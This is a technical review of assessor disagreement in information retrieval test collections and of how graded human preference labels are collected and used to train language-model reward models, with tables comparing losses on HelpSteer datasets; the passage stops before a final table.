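Saracevic (2008), in *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results*, describes a study by Sormunen in which nine master's students regraded 5,271 TREC documents on a four-level scale. The students judged 25% of the documents TREC had called relevant to be irrelevant, and another 36% to be only marginally relevant. They changed only 1% of the documents TREC had called irrelevant to relevant.

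In *Binary and Graded Relevance in IR Evaluations* (2005), Kekäläinen tested whether using more than two relevance levels changes how search systems rank. The study used four-level judgments for 21 topics and 90 systems from TREC-7, and for 20 topics and 121 systems from TREC-8. Kekäläinen varied the credit for each level, from equal credit for all relevant documents to weights that strongly favored the highest level. System rankings from nearly binary weights correlated strongly with one another, and the correlations fell as highly relevant documents gained weight.

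Suppose one system finds eight marginally relevant documents, while another finds three marginal and three highly relevant ones. Under binary relevance, the first system wins 8 to 6. If a highly relevant document is worth 3 points and a marginal one 1, the second system wins 12 to 8. Both rankings are valid because the two sets of weights represent users with different needs. A lower τ between binary and graded rankings therefore reflects a difference in user needs, while a lower τ between two assessors indicates that the result depends on whom the researchers asked.

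Heavy weights also make results less reliable. If a highly relevant document is worth 100 points, a few documents per topic decide the result, so errors in judgment have less chance to cancel out. *Predicting Relevance based on Assessor Disagreement* (Demeester, Aly and colleagues, 2015) cites a 2001 study in which Voorhees found graded measures unstable because so few documents were highly relevant. But it also cites Sakai's comparison of 24 measures, in which NDCG was among the most stable graded measures and fairly robust to the choice of gains. Moderate weights therefore seem to avoid most of the problem.

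### Disagreement at the top grades

The extra levels help only if assessors agree on what they mean. Demeester and colleagues had earlier found that assessors disagreed especially strongly about the top grades. By contrast, in an interactive search study by Vakkari and Sormunen, new assessors agreed with TREC's assessors more on highly relevant documents than on less relevant ones. Which grades assessors disagree about most probably depends on the task and on how clearly the instructions define each grade.

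Demeester and colleagues propose using assessor disagreement to set NDCG's gains. Each grade's gain is the estimated probability that a random user would find a document relevant, given that one assessor gave it that grade. They estimate this probability from documents judged by more than one assessor, assuming that assessors can put themselves in a user's position.

Under the usual formula, a document with grade 4 earns 2.14 times the gain of one with grade 3. Suppose that 70% of users would find the grade 4 document relevant and 60% the grade 3 document. If these shares are used as the gains, the higher grade earns only 1.17 times as much. Using shares makes a comparison of systems less sensitive to doubtful differences between grades, but it measures only how many users would accept a document, so one that everyone finds acceptable gets the same gain as one that everyone finds excellent.

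### Assessors with less expertise

Assessors' expertise affects system rankings more clearly than grades do. Palotti and colleagues describe a study by Bailey and colleagues in which experts who had written the topics and experts who hadn't produced nearly the same system rankings, with a τ of 0.96 on one measure and 0.94 on another. When people who were neither experts nor topic writers replaced the topic writers as assessors, τ fell to 0.73 and 0.66.

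Palotti and colleagues found a similar drop in a test of health searches. They compared paid medical students with unpaid students who judged documents in class, and with volunteers who had no medical training. They also calculated τ for random labels:

| Judgments compared with those of paid medical students | τ, precision at ten | τ, mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| A second paid student, where available | 0.90 | 0.95 |
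| Unpaid medical students | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Laypeople | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Random labels | 0.42 | 0.60 |

The agreement between paid students is overstated. Only 13 of the 66 queries had a second paid assessor, so the two rankings were based mostly on the same judgments.

A moderate τ can be misleading. On mean average precision, the unpaid students' τ of 0.64 was barely above the 0.60 for random labels. Random labels probably score this high because unjudged documents count as irrelevant, which favors any system that returns many judged ones.

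The unpaid students were also supposed to judge whether a page would help with the correct diagnosis, but they tended to judge whether it matched the words of the query. A system that matches words well would benefit from this consistent error on every topic, so adding more topics wouldn't remove it.

### A replication with four grades

Voorhees's assessors had long topic descriptions and made binary judgments of news articles. Modern tests often use short passages, four grades and queries with no description. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment under these conditions in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*. Eight academics who work on search regraded passages for the 43 queries of TREC's 2019 Deep Learning test, with two assigned to each query.

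On the four-level scale, the overlap between the original judgments and the new ones was 0.11 to 0.19. Merging the grades into two levels raised it to between 0.45 and 0.48, about what Voorhees had found, so much of the extra disagreement was about the degree of relevance. The new assessors varied more in their use of the lowest and highest grades than in their use of the middle two, and in a pilot they were unsure what separated a relevant passage from a highly relevant one.

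For the query "is cdg airport in main paris", both new assessors wanted a distance or travel time for the higher grades. For the partly relevant grade, one accepted passages that only placed the airport near Paris, while the other considered most of the passages irrelevant. The query had no description, so each assessor decided what the user wanted.

The order of systems remained largely stable even with four grades and vague queries. When Parry and colleagues mixed the original and new judgments, as Voorhees had done, the mean τ was 0.897. When they used only combinations of the new assessors, it was 0.879. Both values are lower than Voorhees's 0.938.

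Rankings were less stable for some of the most advanced systems. Rankers that used large language models, or were trained on their output, moved up or down more than other systems. Rankers built on GPT-4o fell significantly when they reordered results from BM25, a traditional keyword method, but were steadier when a neural retriever supplied the initial list.

Parry and colleagues worry that years of development on the same test have fitted systems to the preferences of its original assessors. Their results are consistent with this but don't prove it. For GPT-4o, they think the most likely cause is instead its sensitivity to the order of the passages.

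They also treated the new assessors as if they were search systems. A ranking by the assessors' average grades had an NDCG@10 of about 0.81 against the original judgments, and the leading systems score between 0.78 and 0.80. The test can no longer reliably separate the best systems from one another or from people. A system that scored well above 0.81 might only be better at predicting the original assessors' judgments. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) explains that this kind of evaluation has a general limit because it treats one person's uncertain judgments as true. A system that matches those judgments gets a perfect score, and no other system can score higher.

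### Preferences, scores and ties

Some disagreement about grades disappears when assessors compare documents directly. Suppose two assessors would rank five documents in the same order, but a strict one accepts only the first as relevant and a lenient one accepts the first three. The overlap between their sets of relevant documents is 1/3. Converting their labels into pairs gives ten comparisons. The assessors agree on a winner in two pairs and on a tie in two. In the other six, one assessor's labels give a winner and the other's give a tie, so they never choose opposite winners. If they compared the documents directly, they would agree on all ten pairs.

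Demeester and colleagues cite research by Carterette and colleagues in which assessors agreed more when judging which of two documents was better than when judging single documents. They also cite a study by Kazai and colleagues, which suggests that seeing two documents together makes assessors more aware of what the user might have meant.

Comparisons between kinds of judgment are cleanest when the same people give all of them. In *Improving the Reliability and Robustness of Information Retrieval Evaluation*, which builds on work from 2017, Yang (2019) did this with crowd workers on nine TREC topics. Each worker saw two documents side by side and had to choose the better one, rate the relevance of each, and state the ratio between them. A group of eight documents produced 12 pairs, in which each document appeared three times.

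Yang's starting point was that ordinary grading scales leave many documents tied. The preference question was a forced choice, but the ratings and ratios can help identify weak choices. However, workers answered all three questions on the same screen, so someone who had just chosen one document might have hesitated to give both the same rating. There could be more ties if workers rated each document on its own.

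### Training on disagreeing assessors

Voorhees found this stability in finished systems, which she did not retrain on the alternative judgments. A NIST slide on her results, *Stability of Laboratory Tests*, raises the question of what happens in filtering, where systems learn from judged documents which new ones to send a user. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* notes that the effect of disagreement may be greater for results that depend on trained classifiers or other extensive manual work. In a TREC test of legal searches, correcting the assessors' errors changed the systems' relative scores considerably.

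Comparing systems reduces thousands of judgments to one average per system, whereas training a ranker uses them to set many parameters. The effect of errors on the ranker depends on the kind of error. Random mistakes shrink the learned Δ, much as deciding ties by coin flip does. If they reverse 20% of pairwise labels, a ranker trained with the Bradley-Terry loss learns a Δ of about 0.99 for a pair with a true Δ of 2.

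An assessor's consistent preference, such as one for longer documents, is worse for training than random noise, because more labels from the same assessor make the ranker learn that preference more precisely. In a comparison of finished systems, the same preference would matter only if some systems returned longer documents than others. Spreading training labels over many assessors helps if their preferences differ, because each assessor's preference then acts more like random noise. It doesn't help with a preference they all share.

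In *Impact of Assessor Disagreement on Ranking Performance* (2012), Metrikov, Pavlu and Aslam showed that a ranker with a perfect score on one assessor's labels can score much lower on another's. They argued that this could largely explain why learned rankers seemed to stop improving. According to *Overview of EIREX 2010* (2012), when Voorhees treated one TREC-4 assessor's relevant documents as a search result and scored them with another's judgments, precision was between 0.605 and 0.819. Such disagreement limits the score a ranker can reach, but these results don't show how much better the ranker would have been with more consistent training labels.

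Training on grades can make some assessor disagreements more harmful. In LambdaRank, a pair graded 4 and 3 gets eight times the weight of a pair graded 1 and 0 at the same positions in the same list. If assessors disagree most about the top grades, some of the least reliable labels have the largest effect on training. In *Optimizing nDCG Gains by Minimizing Effect of Label Inconsistency* (2013), Metrikov, Pavlu and Aslam derived the gains from how often assessors confused two grades, so that grades assessors couldn't tell apart earned nearly the same gain. They reported that this gave rankers a better training objective.

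A more direct test would train the same ranker separately on each assessor's labels, then score every version with the judgments of someone who labeled none of the training data. Neither Voorhees's data nor the 2025 replication includes such a test. Both support using one trained assessor per topic to compare systems, but good training data could require quite a different number of assessors.

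## How people grade language model responses, and what developers do with the grades

A language model response can be correct but rambling and badly formatted, and each rater has to decide how much each fault matters. How useful the grades are for training depends on how consistently raters decide this and on what developers do when raters disagree.

### What the grades mean in NVIDIA's datasets

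In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues gave raters written rules for grading how much better one response was than another. Raters were to consider first whether a response followed the instructions, then its correctness, formatting and clarity. "Much better" applied when, for example, one answer was correct and the other was wrong. "Better" was for a clear difference, often between two acceptable responses. "Slightly better" was for minor differences or personal taste, and raters were not supposed to use it if the responses differed in correctness.

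Under these rules, a grade reflects how serious a difference is, regardless of how many people would notice it. Liu, Pan and colleagues propose instructions that instead define "slightly better" by the share of people who prefer a response, so a soft label of 0.75 fits their definition but not NVIDIA's.

Raters who found two responses tied in all other respects had to prefer the shorter one. Forced choices on near ties in this dataset are therefore not random, and they train a reward model to favor shorter responses. The rule may also partly explain why raters often agreed on which response was better when both had the same helpfulness grade.

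Scale AI, a data-labeling company, sent each pair of responses to three to five raters. Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar grades, but dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points. For example, grades of −3, −1, 2 and 3 reduce to −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the pair would be dropped. This rule removed 10% of the pairs. Of the rest, 22% averaged to 0 after rounding, 33% to "slightly better" for one of the responses, and 45% to a stronger preference. Excluding the pairs that rounded to 0 left 7,118.

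Because the filter requires the three grades to span at most two points, they can average close to zero only if each is −1 or 1. A zero from three raters is therefore always a two-to-one split between slight preferences. Treated as a vote share, that split gives a Δ of 0.69.

HelpSteer3-Preference uses the same scale and filter on 40,476 pairs, with more than 6,400 raters. Raters needed a relevant degree for science questions and work experience for code. A different company, Translated, managed the multilingual part. Zeros are much rarer here, at 5.6% of training pairs. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, count 38,459 training pairs, of which 36,299 have a winner.

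The distribution of grades varies between parts of the data:

| Data | Company | Source of prompts | Most common grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Scale AI | ShareGPT | near 0 |
| HelpSteer3, general and science | Scale AI | WildChat | near −2 and 2 |
| HelpSteer3, code | Scale AI | ShareGPT | near −2 and 2 |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT | near 0 |

ShareGPT and WildChat are collections of real conversations with chatbots, and WildChat is more recent. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give stronger judgments, or that the ShareGPT prompts were easier and produced smaller differences. Neither explanation alone fits all four rows, since both patterns appear among Scale AI's raters and among ShareGPT prompts. If the company's training did affect the grades, a grade of 2 means different things in different parts of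 the dataset, and a loss that weights pairs by grade will give some parts too much influence.

### How far raters agree

Wang and colleagues measure agreement with quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between two raters' grades) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

A κ of 0 means raters agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means they always give the same grade. The measure depends only on the distance between grades, so −1 and 1, which favor different responses, count as no further apart than 1 and 3, which favor the same one. κ therefore combines agreement about which response is better with agreement about how much better it is.

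Agreement between annotators on the raw HelpSteer2 comparisons, measured by κ, was 0.489, which Wang and colleagues call moderate. Keeping the three most similar grades for each pair and dropping pairs whose grades varied widely raised κ to 0.843, and dropping the zeros raised it to 0.878. For HelpSteer3, κ was 0.890 after filtering.

The filtered figures are weak evidence of agreement because the filter itself would produce high ones. If three raters chose among the six grades at random, the two-point rule would remove 72% of the pairs, and the remaining pairs would have a κ of about 0.8. The raw figure of 0.489 is more informative. The rule's removal of only 10% of the real pairs is also more informative, although having up to five grades to choose from made it easier for a pair to pass.

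Agreement on which response is better, ignoring by how much, is easier to interpret. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) cites agreement rates of 73–77% for summaries and 63% for Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. If all pairs were equally hard, 63% agreement would mean that each rater picks the more popular response about 75% of the time, which corresponds to a Δ of 1.1. At that Δ, by the earlier calculation, a seven-level label is worth a little more than one and a half binary labels if raters use the levels consistently.

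Khorasani and colleagues tested whether strong grades predict the winner more reliably than slight ones. Using HelpSteer3, they hid one rater's grade and looked at pairs where the other raters agreed on the winner. When the visible grades averaged 1.5 or less, the hidden rater agreed with the others 96.35% of the time. When they averaged more than 1.5, the hidden rater always agreed.

But NVIDIA's filter guarantees the second result. An average above 1.5 requires at least one grade of 2 or 3, and a vote for the other response would differ from that grade by at least three points. The filter would have removed either that vote or the whole pair. Testing whether strong preferences are more reproducible would require the unfiltered grades.

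Having the same person judge the same responses twice avoids this problem. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants who had chosen a winner picked the same response again three days later in 68% of cases. The rate was higher for strong preferences than for slight ones, but the sample was small. Because a person's choices can vary in this way, two people with identical tastes will sometimes disagree.

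### Why raters disagree

Adding more raters cancels out random errors but not differences in taste. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), which classifies the causes of disagreement, similarly separates random variation from systematic variation, which a model can learn. It traces disagreement to the data, the task and the raters, and notes that these interact. For example, different groups of people may read an ambiguous text differently.

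In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied why raters disagree, using two datasets that keep each rater's individual judgments. For HelpSteer2, they inferred each rater's preference from the grades that rater gave the two responses. For MultiPref, four raters compared each of 10,000 pairs and could choose a tie, a slight preference or a significant one. Raters preferred opposite responses, with at least one significant preference among them, in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs.

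Three of the researchers then read 50 such pairs from each dataset and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair. The most common were:

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

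One unclear prompt asked the model to pretend to be a database server. In one response, the model introduced itself as a server, and in the other it showed a command line and waited for input. Both readings of the prompt are reasonable, so a rater's choice depends on which one the rater had in mind. In another pair, about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response had 356 words and the other had 53.

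Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not mistakes. The evidence is suggestive but limited. The researchers inferred the causes from the responses and coded only pairs on which raters had disagreed. Raters also agree on many pairs that differ in length, so a length difference may often have been present without causing the disagreement. With 50 pairs, a share of 20% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

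Better tools can also help raters identify mistakes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a family of reward models, reports a test in which response pairs with human-verified labels were labeled again. On objective tasks, people without AI tools matched 81% of the verified labels, while a combination of AI labeling and human curation matched 87%. On other tasks, the figures were 76% and 77%. This fits the idea that tools mainly help with facts that raters would otherwise get wrong.

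*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that for 18.6% of prompts, filtering out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful. The filtering also moved the average rating by 13.2 points. The paper finds that the inconsistency leaned in a particular direction, so developers can't count on it to cancel out in a large dataset.

### Ties and split votes

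Suppose four raters compare the two responses about the necklace. If all four call them equally good, the average label is 0.5. If two find the long response significantly better and two find the short one significantly better, the average is also 0.5. The soft-label loss is therefore the same in both cases, and it pulls the two rewards together.

In the first case, the policy can give either response and nobody minds, but in the second, half of the users get a response they consider much worse whichever one it gives. Mixing the two responses doesn't help, because the policy satisfies half of the users on average whether it gives the long answer 90% of the time or 10%. To do better, it would need information about which kind of user is asking, or it would have to write a third response that suits both kinds, perhaps a short answer with an offer of more detail.

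A reward difference of zero is still the right average for both pairs, but it leaves out the chance to improve on the split vote. It also doesn't show how often a policy will disappoint someone, which matters to a developer who wants to serve people with different tastes.

In practice, reward models often don't even give split votes a small difference. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness grades, which run from 1 to 5, using the combined grades of all raters. They then measured the average gap between its scores for the two responses in each pair:

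| Raters' judgments | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Agreement on a winner | 1.57 |
| Majority tie | 0.86 |
| Opposite winners | 1.22 |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 1.34 |

The gap on strongly split pairs was closer to the gap on pairs with an agreed winner than to the gap on ties. The measure ignores which response scored higher, so random errors in the scores can only widen the gap. This may explain why even ties have a gap of 0.86, but not why split pairs have a larger one. A policy trained on this model would move strongly toward one side when its users disagree.

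Neither NVIDIA's released grades nor ordinary comparison labels help developers much in identifying controversial pairs. The two-point filter removes strongly split pairs or the dissenting votes in them, so developers can't identify these pairs from the filtered data. The loss is considerable, since Zhang and colleagues found significant preferences on both sides in 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

A model with a separate noise level for each pair could distinguish the two cases. At Δ = 0, the ordered logit with the thresholds from the earlier example predicts that a third of raters will call a tie and about 5% will give the top grade in each direction. Four ties suggest less noise than this, and two top grades in each direction suggest much more.

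Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on every rater's judgment, and it predicts a range of rewards for each response instead of one number. It was better than standard reward models at distinguishing pairs of responses that raters disagreed about from pairs they agreed on, with an AUROC 0.16 higher. AUROC here is the chance that a model ranks a random disputed pair as more controversial than a random agreed one.

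Khorasani and colleagues also learn a scale for each prompt, but they fit it to the mismatch between the combined grades and the reward differences of models trained on other prompts, rather than to individual votes. They caution that the scale may reflect errors in those models as well as uncertainty among raters. Most prompts in their data have only one pair of responses, which isn't enough to identify a separate scale, so they predict the scale from features of the prompt.

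Collecting grades for each response as well as comparisons can reveal differences between raters who have the same preferences. One rater might give two responses 5 and 4, while another gives them 2 and 1. Both prefer the first response by one point, so their comparisons look the same, although the second rater dislikes both responses. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that binary comparisons hide such differences even when a dataset keeps each rater's labels, and it recommends collecting several kinds of feedback.

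### Whether strength carries over to another format

Broukhim and colleagues tested whether people grade a response the same way when they read it and when they hear it. They took 100 prompts with two responses each from PRISM, a public dataset of conversations, and converted the responses to speech. Ninety-four participants each rated responses in one format on a slider from 1 to 100 with the numbers hidden, then chose the better response or called a tie. Each response got eight to ten ratings per format.

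The measure of consistency was the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the responses themselves. For a single rater it was 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio, a difference that could be due to chance. Averaging over more raters raises it. If one rater has a reliability of r, the average of k raters has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For text, this gives 0.49 with three raters, 0.61 with five and 0.74 with nine. NVIDIA's raters were better trained and had detailed rules, so three of them are probably more reliable than three of these participants. But the calculation shows how noisy a single unguided grade can be, and many preference datasets have only one grade per pair.

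The response with the higher average rating was the same in text and audio for only 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would give. If format made no difference and the rating gaps between paired responses were as reliable as the ratings themselves, the two groups should have agreed on about 78. The gaps are probably less reliable, because some of the consistency in the ratings comes from differences between prompts, which cancel out within a pair. So noise explains part of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. The two groups agreed more often when Broukhim and colleagues counted only pairs with a large gap, which is some evidence that the strength of a preference helps predict whether it will carry over to the other format.

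When participants picked a winner, their two ratings differed by an average of 41.7 points for text and 27.9 for audio. When they called a tie, the ratings differed by 3 to 4 points in both formats. Broukhim and colleagues interpret the smaller audio gap as a lower threshold for choosing a winner. The average gap doesn't measure that threshold directly, however, and it would also be larger for text if readers noticed bigger differences. Either way, the same number of points doesn't mean the same thing in both formats, so a developer who turns rating gaps into margins or soft labels would need to recalibrate them.

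In both formats, participants gave slightly higher ratings to the response they saw or heard second. The experiment balanced the order, so differences in model quality can't explain this. This makes it more likely that the preference for second responses in HelpSteer2 also came partly from the order. "Slightly better" labels account for 3.7 of the 5.1 percentage points of imbalance in HelpSteer2, and a small order effect should matter most in such close comparisons.

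Results also differ between formats within text. For HelpSteer2, κ was 0.389 when Zhang and colleagues inferred preferences from the two item grades, and a raw 0.489 for direct comparisons. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues also got relatively poor results when they trained Bradley-Terry reward models on preferences inferred from item grades.

### What developers do with the grades

Meta collected four levels of preference strength for both Llama 2 and Llama 3 but used them as margins only for Llama 2. According to the passage that Chen and colleagues quote from Meta's report, DPO training for Llama 3 used only pairs labeled "significantly better" or "better" and discarded pairs with similar responses. Pairs with either label counted the same.

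Llama 3's developers thus used the grades to filter its DPO data. Such filtering can discard a large part of a dataset. The same rule would keep only 45% of the HelpSteer2-Preference pairs that passed NVIDIA's disagreement filter. In 2026, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used an even stricter rule. Its reward-model experiments kept only the "much better" judgments, 291 of 821, because slight preferences were so inconsistent when the comparisons were repeated.

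The developers of Qwen2, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, created wide gaps between paired responses without asking people for grades. Chen and colleagues report that the developers sampled several responses from the current policy, scored them with a reward model, and paired the best with the worst. This costs less than human grading, but the reward model's mistakes carry over into the labels. If it overrates long responses, the longest one is more likely to win its pair, and choosing the highest and lowest scores makes this worse.

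Other developers use the grades in the loss. Apple has trained a reward model with soft labels. NVIDIA used the grade as a weight when training its 2025 reward models for HelpSteer3, and in 2026 Khorasani and colleagues used it as a margin in DPO on the same data. Both left out pairs graded zero.

A developer with plenty of clear pairs loses little by discarding the rest, so Meta's choices don't show that slight preferences are useless. NVIDIA pays three to five specialists to judge each pair and keeps the slight preferences. The difference could simply reflect cost. Discarding close pairs also removes both noisy labels and true ties, so even if it improves a model, it isn't clear which removal helped. To find out whether the grades themselves help, a developer would have to train the same model on the same pairs with and without them.

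Lambert describes current training as a combination of methods, in which preference training now mostly shapes style and reinforcement learning on checkable answers improves skills such as mathematics. People don't need to grade answers that a program can check, so their grades are most useful for questions of length, format and tone. Zhang and colleagues found that raters disagreed most often on those same questions.

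## Experiments that train reward models on graded labels

To measure what grades add, researchers have to train the same reward model on the same pairs, once with the grades and once without. Few experiments do exactly this. Some compare graded losses only with one another, and others use simulated grades. Most of the experiments report accuracy on RewardBench, a test set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. A reward model gets a prompt right if it scores the better response higher. The overall score averages accuracy across four categories: chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning.

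### Binary and graded losses on the same pairs

In an early comparison for Llama 2 in 2023, Meta trained a helpfulness reward model without margins, with small margins and with large ones. Margins raised accuracy slightly, mostly on pairs that raters had marked as clearly different, but large margins slightly lowered it on the closest pairs.

Wang and colleagues made a fuller comparison with HelpSteer2-Preference. They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model with 70 billion parameters, on the 6,766 training pairs that had a winner. They tried the plain Bradley-Terry loss, a margin equal to the grade, and their own loss, which uses the grade as a weight. They also trained a regression model, which predicts the helpfulness grade of a single response by minimizing the squared error. It scored 93.0% on RewardBench by itself, and the team then used it as a second starting point for the other losses:

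| Loss | Starting from the language model | Starting from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Weight | 92.7% | 93.7% |

Weighting by the grade added 1.2 points in one column and 1.0 in the other, while margins added almost nothing. All three losses used the same pairs and left out those with an average grade of 0, so the amount of data can't explain the difference. The gains are small, since 1.2 points would be about 36 prompts if the four categories were the same size. They also varied by category. When training started from the language model, weighting beat the plain loss by 3.2 points on harder chat and 2.7 on safety but trailed it by 1.9 on reasoning.

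The second column shows what the comparisons added to the item grades. Further training with binary labels lowered the regression model's score from 93.0% to 92.7%, and training with margins did not change it. Only the weighted loss improved it. A model trained with the weighted loss without starting from the regression model scored 92.7%, close to the regression model's own score. Item grades and comparison strengths therefore worked about equally well here, and using both worked best.

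### Learned thresholds against margins and weights

Afsharrad and colleagues compared more losses on smaller models. They trained three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and on HelpSteer3, then tested them on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, another benchmark for reward models. Three models, two datasets and two benchmarks make 12 settings. The averages below combine the paper's results for each benchmark:

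| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Settings with the best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% | 1 |
| Weight | 76.8% | 62.0% | 2 |
| Soft label | 73.8% | 59.9% | 1 |
| Ordered logit, symmetric thresholds | 78.5% | 63.8% | 7 |
| Ordered logit, separate thresholds | 75.1% | 60.1% | 0 |
| All-threshold, separate thresholds | 75.3% | 60.7% | 1 |

The symmetric ordered logit did best overall, but its lead over the next-best loss was only 1.7 points on RewardBench and 1.0 on RM-Bench. Both methods with separate thresholds for each side did worse than margins on average, so learning the thresholds isn't enough to improve results. Weights beat margins in 7 of the 12 settings, which is weak support for the ordering that Wang and colleagues found.

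Part of the ordered logit's lead may come from extra data. Its HelpSteer2 training set had 8,677 pairs, including those with a grade of 0, which the loss treats as ties. A loss that weights each pair by its grade would discard those pairs, because their weight would be 0.

These tables don't include the plain Bradley-Terry loss, so they can show which way of using grades works best, but not whether using grades is better than ignoring them. The choice of starting model matters far more than the loss. Trained with weights on HelpSteer2, Llama-3.1-8B scored 75.7% on RewardBench, while the 70-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues trained scored 92.7%.

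### How exact the grades need to be

Afsharrad and colleagues also trained the symmetric ordered logit on deliberately corrupted grades. In one test, they randomly moved a share of the HelpSteer2 grades up or down by one level, so that "better", for example, became either "slightly better" or "significantly better". In another, they replaced grades with random ones.

| Share of grades changed | RewardBench, moved by one level | RewardBench, random grade |
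|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Accuracy didn't fall even when every grade was off by one level. Afsharrad and colleagues credit the learned thresholds, which can adapt to systematic errors. A simpler explanation is that moving a grade by one level never reverses a preference, and the model might have learned mostly from which response was preferred. Training a plain Bradley-Terry model on the same pairs would help distinguish these explanations.

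The first column also gives a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. Accuracy was 3.8 points higher with all the grades damaged than with 75% damaged, although more damage should not improve it. Differences of one or two points in a single setting therefore mean little. The ordered logit did better across several models and datasets, which is stronger evidence than a better result in any one setting.

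The paper describes performance with 25% random grades as matching the undamaged baseline. Accuracy did match on RM-Bench, at 65.5% compared with 65.4% for the baseline. On RewardBench, accuracy fell by 3.9 points, about as much as the chance variation in the first column.

### Error size and the reward scale

In one analysis, Afsharrad and colleagues compared plain Bradley-Terry with the symmetric ordered logit by training Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2 with each loss. The Bradley-Terry model ranked 433 RewardBench pairs wrongly, and the ordered logit model ranked 282 wrongly, which is 35% fewer.

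This is the paper's only direct evidence that grades beat binary labels, and the counts don't fit well with its main results. If they cover all 2,985 prompts, the ordered logit ranked 90.6% correctly, but in the main table it scored 94.1% in ordinary chat and between 72.8% and 89.7% in the other three categories. The counts may come from a different saved version of the model or from a subset of the prompts.

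The paper puts more emphasis on the size of the errors. When the plain model ranked a pair wrongly, it scored the worse response an average of 3.83 points higher than the better one. For the ordered logit, the average was 0.50, which is 87% lower. Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that their model's mistakes are mostly on ambiguous pairs, where it has little confidence.

But the two models' rewards are on different scales. The ordered logit's rewards settled within a few points of zero when a penalty limited its thresholds. A Bradley-Terry model has no comparable limit, and the best reward model that Wang and colleagues trained gave RewardBench responses scores from −33.5 to 2.7.

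Dividing all of the plain model's rewards by 7.6 would leave its rankings unchanged and reduce its average error to 0.50, the same as the ordered logit's. Its largest error would fall from about 20 to 2.6, close to the ordered logit's 2.5 or so. The 87% fall could therefore be almost entirely a difference in scale. A fairer comparison would divide each model's errors by its typical gap on pairs it ranks correctly. Rescaling doesn't affect the difference in the number of errors.

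The scale of the rewards still matters if a developer overlooks it. Under Bradley-Terry, a reward lead of 3.83 for the wrong response means 98% confidence in that response, and a policy trained with the usual β would move strongly toward it. Multiplying β by 7.6 would have the same effect as dividing the rewards by 7.6.

### Predicting the grade of a new pair

An ordered logit predicts a grade as well as a winner, so researchers can check whether its reward differences reflect the strength of a preference. Afsharrad and colleagues report that the symmetric version predicted the exact grade for about 55% of HelpSteer3 validation pairs and came within one level for about 85%. On HelpSteer2 test pairs, the figures were 29.7% and 72.5%.

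The datasets probably explain most of the difference. HelpSteer3 has more than four times as many training pairs as HelpSteer2, and a much smaller share of them have a grade of 0. That grade usually reflects a split vote and is hard to predict from the text. The model overfitted both datasets by a similar amount. Its exact accuracy on the training pairs was about 85% for HelpSteer3 and 60% for HelpSteer2, roughly 30 points higher than on new pairs in each case.

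The team also fitted thresholds to the scores of reward models already trained with margins, weights or soft labels, to test whether thresholds have to be learned together with the rewards. The table adds a trivial method that calls every pair a tie, with figures based on the distribution of grades in all of HelpSteer2.

| Method on HelpSteer2 | Exact grade | Within one level |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict a tie | 22% | 55% |
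| Weight, thresholds fitted afterward | 10.9% | 37.1% |
| Margin, thresholds fitted afterward | 16.1% | 48.7% |
| Soft label, thresholds fitted afterward | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| Symmetric ordered logit | 29.7% | 72.5% |

The ordered logit clearly beats always predicting a tie, which is evidence that its reward differences contain information about preference strength. All three alternatives do worse than always predicting a tie, so they are poor baselines. The team fitted their thresholds on the same pairs used to train the reward models, and those thresholds generalized poorly. With margins, for instance, predictions were within one level for 77.8% of the training pairs but only 48.7% of the test pairs. Thresholds fitted on held-out pairs might have done much better, so the paper's conclusion that joint training is essential needs a stronger test.

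### Simulated raters with two, three and five levels

The experiments so far used real grades but gave little evidence of how they compare with a binary baseline. Liu, Pan and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison with simulated grades. They took 77,016 response pairs from a public dataset and scored the responses with a 27-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. They then used the logistic function to convert the difference between the two scores in each pair into a simulated share of people who would prefer the first response.

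The large model predicted near-unanimous preferences for most pairs, which seemed unrealistic for a group of people. The team therefore divided its reward differences by 6.7, so that the most common shares for the preferred response were between 0.6 and 0.7. They then drew labels whose average equaled the share, so their central assumption, that grades are unbiased, holds by construction.

They trained two small models on each kind of label, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, and averaged five runs. "Exact share" means that the model trained on the share itself:

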